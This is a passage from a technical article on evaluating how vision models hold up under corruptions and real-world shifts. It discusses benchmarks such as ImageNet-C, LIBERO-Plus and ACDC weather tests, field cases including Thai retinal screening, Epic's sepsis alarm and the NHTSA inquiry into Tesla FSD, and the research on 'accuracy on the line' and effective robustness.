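| Newer | 76% | 40% | 36 | 47% | 2.5 |

The two are equally robust when compared by the absolute drop in percentage points. The newer one looks more robust by the relative drop, which is the share of accuracy lost, and the older one looks more robust by the growth in errors. All three calculations are correct, and a vendor can choose whichever looks best.

Someone deciding whether to use a component in fog mainly needs to know how well it performs in fog. Both kinds of drop compare that performance with performance in conditions the component is no longer in. They are useful for diagnosis, because a large drop suggests that something in the condition can be fixed. A report that gives both the clean and the perturbed score lets readers calculate any version of the drop.

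### Newer models on corrupted images

ImageNet-C is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025) tested image features that a large network had learned without labels, and reports the best robustness to these corruptions among the models it compared. But CLIP, the widely used modern model trained on pictures with captions, can still do badly. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 25.7%, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model while it is in use, raised the average only to 26.3%. These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7%.

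CLIP did well when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, as the last section described, but it did poorly under noise. Results under one kind of damage are therefore a poor guide to results under another.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied corruptions of this kind to COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Every object detector they tested also got steadily worse as severity rose, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the type of corruption.

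*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the mCE to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It uses 49 corruption types, most of them at three severities, and replaces AlexNet with a vision-language model as the reference. On MMBench, a set of general questions, the most robust model was Qwen3-VL-30B, which made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the most robust was InternVL3.5-14B, which made 85.0% as many.

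Robustness is harder to measure in vision-language models than in plain classifiers, because some questions can be answered from their wording alone. A model that ignores the picture would appear perfectly robust, since its score wouldn't drop when the picture is ruined. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore adds a measure that compares the drop in score with how much the picture had contributed to the score, and the models rank differently on it.

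### Five detectors in real bad weather

The weather study mentioned earlier, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, is more relevant to the pedestrian detector because it uses images of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. It trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from the United States. It then tested them on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and on 3,134 images from ACDC, a set of bad-weather and night scenes recorded in Switzerland. None of the detectors was trained on bad-weather images.

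The study's main metric is mAP50, the mean average precision at the usual overlap requirement of one half. Cars, buses, trucks and people count equally in the average. A value of 0.68 doesn't mean the detector finds 68% of objects.

Some entries in the table are calculated from the study's class results or percentage drops. The last column is the average of the four ACDC scores divided by the clear score.

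| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.256 | 73% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.316 | 75% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 | 80% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 | 69% |

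Fog caused almost no drop in the detectors' scores, and three of the five scored higher in fog than in clear weather. Scores were 16% to 35% lower in rain and snow than in clear weather, and 50% to 63% lower at night.

The study calls Faster R-CNN the most robust of the five because it retains the largest share of its score. But YOLO11m scores higher on clear days, at night, and in fog, rain and snow, so a buyer who chose by share retained would get the worse detector for every condition. Relative and absolute drops can also rank detectors differently. At night, DETR has the largest relative drop (63%) but the smallest absolute drop (0.18), because its clear-day score was already low.

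DETR's result is also weak evidence about transformers, the type of network it represents. The study trained all five detectors for 100 passes through the data with the same learning rate, but DETR is known to need much longer training than the others. Its score of 0.28 even in clear weather suggests that it was undertrained.

### What the average over classes hides

The results by class differ far more than the averages do. These are the scores of YOLO11m, with the number of objects of each class in the night images:

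| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.652 | 2,000 |
| Bus | 0.623 | 0.693 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.392 | 0.057 | 22 |
| Person | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.418 | 829 |

Scores for cars hardly drop except at night. Scores for buses fall by more than half in rain and in snow, and scores for trucks fall by 91% at night. For people, the drops are 10% in fog and in snow, 24% in rain and 35% at night.

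The average score rose in fog, although the detector got worse at finding people. The rise depends on the bus score, which is based on 23 buses in the fog images. If that score had stayed at its clear-weather value, the average in fog would have been 0.670, slightly below the clear-weather average. A developer looking only at the averages would conclude that fog was harmless and miss the drop in performance on pedestrians.

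The night figure has a similar weakness, because buses and trucks account for almost three quarters of YOLO11m's drop at night, and there were only 79 of them. For cars and people alone, the average falls from 0.735 to 0.535, a relative drop of 27%, compared with 54% when buses and trucks are included. Darkness is still the worst condition for both cars and people.

The three YOLO detectors each found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, and Faster R-CNN found 9. By the Wilson formula from the first section, 5 out of 22 gives an interval for recall from 10% to 43%. The uncertainty may be larger still, because the formula assumes 22 independent trucks and one truck may appear in several images. The study gives no intervals, and each detector was trained only once, so small differences such as 0.316 against 0.317 are not meaningful.

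The figures for people rest on more data and are the most useful for automatic braking. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the images in clear weather and 36% at night. Its precision barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Someone who checked only the detector's reports would therefore not notice the drop, because the extra errors at night are people it never reported.

The study's check on confidence scores has the same limitation, because it includes only the objects a detector reports. It groups these reports by confidence and compares the stated confidence with the share that are correct. The average gap for YOLO11m was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence scores were slightly more accurate at night. But this gap doesn't reflect missed objects, and Becker and colleagues point out that a detector may report nothing because it is unable to see.

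### Is it the weather?

The clear images and the bad-weather images come from different countries and different cameras, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with weather. For example, Swiss buses don't look like American ones, which could explain part of the large losses on buses in rain and snow.

The fog images also come from ACDC, so if the change of country and camera had greatly lowered the scores at night, it should have lowered them in fog too. The fog scores dropped little or not at all, so darkness probably caused most of the drop at night, at least for cars and people. This check is imperfect because the fog scenes may have been easier in other ways, with larger or fewer objects, and because it relies on only 23 buses, the class where the doubt is greatest.

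A better control would use clear daytime images from the same Swiss streets and the same camera. ACDC includes photographs of its scenes in normal conditions, so a follow-up study could label those and measure how much of the loss remains. Until then, the result is best read as the combined effect of moving an American clear-weather detector to Switzerland and using it in bad weather, not the effect of rain alone. A car maker could realistically make both changes at once.

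### Robot arms with a moved camera

Robotics researchers have recently run many tests of this kind. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks of this type. Current models succeed on them about 95% of the time, so it is hard to tell which model is better.

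*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) therefore alters the tasks in seven ways. According to *DIVA* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it has 10,030 variants, and the official procedure trains models only on the unaltered tasks. *JevVLA* (2026) gives these success rates for its baseline model:

| What changes | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Background textures | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 85.6% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 82.0% |
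| Image noise and similar damage | 81.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | 72.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 65.0% |

Rewording the instructions caused slightly more failures than noisy images did, even though the task stayed the same. A different starting position for the arm was the most harmful change. This is another kind of distribution shift rather than strictly a perturbation, because the arm then has to make different movements.

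*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same two weak points in six other models. On average, the models succeeded 58.3% of the time when the camera changed and 60.4% when the robot changed. The worst results were 40.2% for one model with a changed camera and 38.4% for another with a changed robot. Changes in lighting did little harm. The paper's explanation is that a model can recognise a bowl under a different lamp, but after the camera moves, the same position in the image corresponds to a different position on the table. This fits the results, but the paper compares only success rates and doesn't test the mechanism.

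Under these changes, even the most stable of the six models had a success rate 11 percentage points lower than on unaltered tasks. OpenPI had the highest average under the changes, 85.3%, but ranked below several other models on unaltered tasks.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) has a clearer example of such a reversal:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Perturbed tasks | Points lost | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
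| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 | 62% |

Someone choosing by the ordinary score would pick AVA-VLA for its one-point lead and lose almost nine points under perturbation. Here both kinds of drop agree with the absolute result, unlike in the weather study. *LIBERO-MOR* recommends reading absolute and relative figures together, partly because another of its models, UniVLA, has the lowest success both on unaltered tasks and under perturbation.

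Some perturbations affect the model by routes other than its camera. In *LIBERO-MOR*, a delay between the model's command and the arm's movement left models with only 48% of their normal success on average, and no model kept more than 59%. Extra objects on the table were much less harmful, with 78% retained. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps every task the same and changes eleven features of the robot and its surroundings, such as the camera mounting, the control rate, the height of the table and the wear on the gripper pads. It ran nine models for 500 attempts in each condition. Training on altered images didn't help with faults that leave the images unchanged, and teams that test only image corruptions won't find those faults.

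All of these robots are simulated, so the tests can repeat a task with only one thing changed, which is difficult with a real arm. This gives a cleaner estimate of each perturbation's effect than the weather study can, but it doesn't establish how often a real camera gets knocked out of place.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Outside the laboratory, the equipment, the people and the working routines usually change together, and one number can hide several causes.

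Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. In earlier studies it had a recall above 90% and a false alarm rate below 10%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues followed its introduction at 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). The system rejects photographs it classifies as too poor to grade, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%.

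Many of the nurses took photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, so the pictures had blurred or dark areas. Slow internet connections added delays. Patients whose pictures the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work.

A recall of 90% on accepted photographs excludes the refused ones. If disease were equally common in both groups, and each photograph stood for one patient, the system would identify 90% of the cases in the 79% of photographs it accepted, or about 71% of all cases. Finding the cases among the refused photographs would depend on whether those patients kept the second appointment. Refusing a bad picture is still better than guessing, and a later trial suggests that the grading itself remained accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*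 (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) found a recall of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand.

So the gap came from a perturbation, poor light, which resulted from working practice. The developers had set an image quality standard that busy clinics with ordinary rooms could not meet. Nothing in these results suggests that Thai patients' eyes caused the gap.

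### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from medical records and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

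The supplier had quoted an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.64. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

At the threshold the researchers examined, which was within the supplier's recommended range, the alarm went off in 18% of stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a recall of 33%, and 12% of its alarms were correct. The low precision follows from the odds formula in the last section. The false alarm rate was 17%, so *R*/*F* was 33/17, or about 1.9. An alarm therefore increased the odds of sepsis only about twofold, and they remained low because sepsis occurred in under 7% of stays.

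Differences in patient population, working practice and the definition of sepsis probably caused the drop. Epic developed the model on records from three other health systems, gathered between 2013 and 2015, and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Hospitals also vary in how quickly they order tests and antibiotics, and a model trained on their records can learn to use these habits as signs of disease.

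The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because that would require applying both definitions of sepsis to both groups of patients. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can retrain a model on its own patients, but if the hospital and the supplier define sepsis differently, retraining on the supplier's labels will leave much of the performance gap.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

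The largest field case, which is still open, involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system steers and brakes while supervised by a driver who must be ready to take over. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility.

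By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes from the crashes it reviewed that FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes described in Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that the agency must complete this analysis before it can pursue a recall.

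The suspected defect has two parts. Poor visibility is a perturbation that degrades the cameras' view of the road. But the regulator's formal complaint concerns Tesla's degradation detection system, a run-time monitor that is supposed to notice the problem and alert the driver. Tesla told NHTSA that an updated version of this monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

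How people use the system probably matters as well, because a driver who trusts it may react late even to a good warning. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about public statements such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", Elon Musk's reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

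That sentence is the closest thing in this case to a quoted performance figure for poor visibility. There is no proper observed figure either, because nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a rate without the distance driven in fog or glare. Nor can these crashes show that poor visibility raises the risk, since investigators selected them because visibility was poor. The count may also be too low, as NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting in some periods.

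The July letter asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object, and the maximum distance at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the visibility range or fog density where known. If Tesla has these measurements, they could show how much each condition reduces detection distance, which can't be determined from the crashes.

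Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, but not for the one about detection distances (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after another crash in October, lists about 3.2 million vehicles covered and no step in the visibility inquiry since the March upgrade.

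## Do ordinary test scores or artificial perturbations predict field performance?

A team that cannot easily test its pedestrian detector in real fog can rely on the ordinary test score, assuming that a detector that scores higher there will do better in all conditions, or it can add simulated fog to its clear images and test on those. Either method might predict which of several detectors will do best in use, or how well a particular one will do, though the second is much harder to predict.

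The five detectors in the weather study ranked in the same order in fog as in clear weather, and in almost the same order in rain, in snow and at night, where Faster R-CNN overtook the smallest YOLO model. The clear-weather scores were therefore a good guide to rank, but they did not predict that scores would fall by half or more at night.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that ordinary test scores predict field performance comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and tested each on held-out data from its training source ("familiar" data) and on data from a different source ("shifted" data).

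They plotted each model as a dot, with its familiar accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Both axes use a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This spreads out differences near 100%, where one point of accuracy is harder to gain. On many pairs of datasets, the dots fell very close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

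| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with computed fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |

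The wildlife row covers models pretrained on ImageNet. Models trained only on the wildlife pictures had a different fitted line, with an R² of only 0.536.

Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the training settings moved a model only along the line. Miller and colleagues also cite parallel work that found such lines in object detection, so the pattern isn't confined to classifiers.

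Accuracy can drop a lot even when the points lie close to a line. The line predicts no drop only if it runs along the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, and the measured lines mostly ran below it. The next table uses a line through the middle of the probit plot with a slope of 0.7, the slope in a simulation from the same paper.

| Familiar accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
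| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The order of the models is perfectly preserved, and the best one makes five times as many errors as its test score suggests.

A high R² can also hide reversals among close competitors. If a plot includes everything from crude classifiers to the best networks, a line can account for nearly all the variation and still rank the top two in the wrong order. The robot model that led by one point on unaltered tasks and trailed by almost nine on perturbed ones is an example. Such reversals matter because buyers usually choose among models with similar scores.

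To draw the line for fog, a team needs labelled fog images and several models to test on them. With those images, it can test its own detector directly, so the line is most useful afterwards, for guessing how the next version will do.

### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Suppose there are two classes, and the inputs from each form a round, bell-shaped cloud with spread *σ*. The clouds are centred at *μ* and −*μ*, in a space with *d* dimensions. A linear classifier splits this space with a flat boundary, whose direction is a vector *θ*. Its accuracy on familiar data satisfies

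$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion. Now let conditions change. The distance between the clouds is multiplied by *α* and their spread by *γ*, and the centres also move by an amount *β* in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

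The first term is a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*, the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*d*, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given *θ*. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the last term is very small and the relationship is almost a straight line.

The paper presents its two round clouds as a simplification of real images, but the theory identifies two assumptions that matter. One is that the spread changes by the same factor in all directions. Ordinary Gaussian noise violates this because it is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. With this noise added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44. With noise shaped to vary in the same way as the images, it was 0.93.

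The other assumption is that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. This assumption fails if all the models rely on the same shortcut, such as the grass around cows, and the new pictures lack it. Then the last term of the equation may not be small.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy on familiar data explains most of the differences in accuracy on shifted data, a model that does well on shifted data may just be a good model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define *effective robustness* as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the line predicts:

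$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is familiar accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy, and *β* is now the function that gives the shifted accuracy the line predicts for a given familiar accuracy. The line is fitted only to standard models, those without special training for robustness.

In their example, one model scores 80% on familiar data and 75% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. On the illustrative line above, the expected shifted scores are 72.2% and 81.5%. The first model's effective robustness is therefore +2.8 points and the second's is −5.5, although the second scores one point higher on the shifted data.

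Effective robustness can rise while a model's accuracy falls. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with slightly different frames from the same video. But ResNet-50 networks with such training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy *relative robustness* and say a useful training method should score above zero on both.

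Few methods improved effective robustness. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, and it helped only a little. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A network trained on 300 million images collected by Google showed no gain in effective robustness.

### Where the line breaks or bends

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. The task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a hospital absent from the training data. Ordinary test scores would therefore give a hospital almost no help in choosing between two such models. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove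 the spread, but adding strong artificial variation to the training images reduced it considerably.

In other cases the relation is tight but curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets made up of a large and a small group of pictures. In one kind of dataset, the large group shows cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the small group shows cats outdoors and dogs indoors. About 90% of the training data came from the large group and 10% from the small one, while the shifted test had equal shares. When they plotted accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other, the points formed a crescent, which remained curved on a probit scale.

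Along part of this curve, models that did better on the large group did worse on the small one. With invented numbers:

| | Large group | Small group | Familiar mix (90/10) | Shifted mix (50/50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| Model B | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |

Model B gains three points on the ordinary test by relying more on the background, and loses five when the mix changes.

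To test what causes the curve, Liang and colleagues varied only how strongly the misleading cue went with the correct answer, keeping the number of training pictures and the sizes of the groups fixed. The stronger this association was, the more the relation curved. In datasets with a rare group but no misleading cue, the probit plot was straight. The shape of the relation therefore depends on whether the training data contain a shortcut, which a team often doesn't know. When the data do contain one, a straight-line forecast tends to be too optimistic, including one made from unlabelled images.

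When some training labels are wrong, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this happened when models learned from coloured digits and satellite images in which a misleading cue accompanied the answer, and memorised the wrong labels too. On the satellite images, higher accuracy on familiar data again went with higher accuracy on shifted data when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors.

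### Does averaging produce the line?

Two recent papers argue that the linear relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift is due in large part to how researchers test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* objects to the choice of data, arguing that shortcuts still work in most popular benchmarks of distribution shift. The images change, but the misleading cue still usually accompanies the right answer, so models that exploit it keep their advantage. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift would expose such models, and under those conditions the linear relationship disappears.

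The other objection is that averaging over a whole test set can hide subsets where the relation reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which better familiar accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy, and found large ones. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 no linear relation and −1 a perfect falling line.) The correlation on the whole set can still be positive because accuracy on the remaining images rises steeply enough with familiar accuracy to outweigh the decline on the subset.

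The subsets varied a lot in size. For example, about 6% of the images in a set of sketches qualified, compared with roughly half of the comments in a set of online comments.

Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that had played no part in selecting the images, because an algorithm that picks images to make the correlation negative could simply be fitting noise. The correlation was still negative on these models, though weaker when their designs differed from those of the models used for selection. Randomly chosen subsets showed a positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the selected subsets reflect a real pattern and aren't simply the hard cases.

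For most of the datasets, nobody can say what the selected images have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images showed a certain type of lung-lining condition, only modestly more than the 61% in the whole set. A team therefore can't easily turn such a subset into an operating condition like "rain at night".

Salaudeen and colleagues mention another possible reply, that a cue isn't misleading if it helps across the whole shifted set. This is reasonable if one cares about the average. But a car maker's new detector could be better on average and still be worse at finding, say, people in wheelchairs, and the average wouldn't show that problem.

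### Do corruptions predict natural shifts?

A test on artificially damaged images might reveal shortcuts that the ordinary score can miss. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The conditions included 38 kinds of corruption and seven natural shifts, which used unaltered photographs and video frames. One natural shift was ImageNet-V2, and another showed household objects in unusual positions and settings.

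Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Several models did much better than expected on corrupted pictures but no better than expected on new photographs. For adversarial inputs, the correlation was −0.05. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

That counts against the idea of a general robustness score. It is weaker evidence about fog, because none of the seven natural shifts consists of bad weather, and there is no obvious reason why resistance to noise should help a model recognise a chair lying on its side. Particular corruptions might still predict particular natural changes, as the paper notes. For instance, brightness and Gaussian blur predicted some shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. But no single corruption was a consistent predictor,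 and training on blurred or brightened pictures gave models no substantial advantage on the new photographs.

### The overlap score

One possible reason for such poor predictions is that corruption benchmarks test some kinds of damage repeatedly and others not at all. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a way to measure this. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also makes it more robust to the other.

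The calculation needs three copies of the same network. One trains on clean pictures only, one also on pictures with corruption *c*₁, and one also on pictures with corruption *c*₂. Let *R* be the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under a corruption. The overlap score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

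where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the networks trained with *c*₁ and *c*₂, and "std" is the one trained on clean pictures. Take blur as *c*₁ and noise as *c*₂, with these invented values of *R*:

| Trained on | Under blur | Under noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean pictures only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clean and blurred pictures | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clean and noisy pictures | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Training on noise raises robustness to noise by 0.40, and training on blur raises it by 0.20, or half as much. Training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.30, and training on noise raises it by 0.12, or 40% as much. The overlap between noise and blur is the average of these two fractions, 0.45. A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself, and a score of 0 means that on balance neither kind of training helps with the other corruption.

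Eight of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions are noises, blurs and pixelation, which overlap heavily with one another. The average score therefore mostly measures resistance to damaged fine detail. Four networks designed to resist corruptions improved more on these eight corruptions than on the other seven. One of them, DeepAugment, cut its corruption error by 22 points on the eight and by 10 on the other seven.

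Laugros and colleagues also found that two corruptions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it, do not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the covered pictures, DeepAugment's corruption error was 72 and ResNet-50's was 63. A square patch only crudely imitates mud on a lens, but a team worried about mud would have learned nothing useful from these networks' ImageNet-C scores.

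### Choosing a better set of corruptions

The same researchers then used overlap to build better benchmarks. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), they sorted 40 corruptions into six groups whose members overlap in similar ways. Five of the groups cover spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortion, and the sixth is a mixture.

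They generated a thousand benchmarks of each type by drawing corruptions at random, and compared accuracy drops on these benchmarks with drops on five natural test sets across 21 kinds of model. The average correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from two groups, 0.72 with six corruptions from six groups, and 0.75 with three corruptions from each of the six groups. Benchmarks with equal numbers of corruptions from each group correlated better with the natural test sets than those with unequal numbers.

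| Natural test set | Three corruptions from each of six groups | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that fooled an earlier network) | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected copy) | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
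| Average | 0.75 | 0.65–0.70 |

The balanced benchmarks are clearly better on three of the test sets, about equal on one and worse on ImageNet-V2, for reasons the authors don't know. So choosing corruptions carefully helps, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves over 40% of the variation in the natural drops unexplained.

The table seems to contradict the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNet-V2. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measure. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, and a generally better network tends to lose less both under corruption and on new photographs. They report checking that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general quality may well play a part. Taori and colleagues subtract what ordinary accuracy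 already predicts, and little correlation remains. If this is right, a good corruption score is decent evidence that a model will hold up under other shifts, but it adds less to the ordinary score than it seems to.

It can also be useful to keep corruptions that rank models in nearly the same way. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, keeps them because they can arise at different stages of the camera pipeline and need different repairs. Testing two such corruptions instead of one adds little when predicting performance in new places, but it can help engineers decide whether to fix the lens or the compression.

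### Simulated weather against real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German-style street images. They tested the models on Cityscapes pictures with the ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, the real bad-weather scenes from the weather study.

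| Artificial | Real | Correlation across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The 0.759 correlation doesn't justify their conclusion that researchers can compare models without photographing real conditions. A correlation of this size leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order, and the study doesn't control for general model quality. The correlation also concerns only rank, so it gives no reason to expect the same drop in real snow as in artificial snow.

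The results for single conditions show that an artificial corruption doesn't necessarily represent the weather it is named after. Artificial frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. Changing the brightness of daytime photographs was, unsurprisingly, a poor substitute for night, since it doesn't add headlights or street lamps.

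ImageNet-C lays its fog over the picture without regard to distance, which may be part of the trouble. Better simulations start from an estimate of how far away each point in the scene is. They use a standard optical model, Koschmieder's law:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

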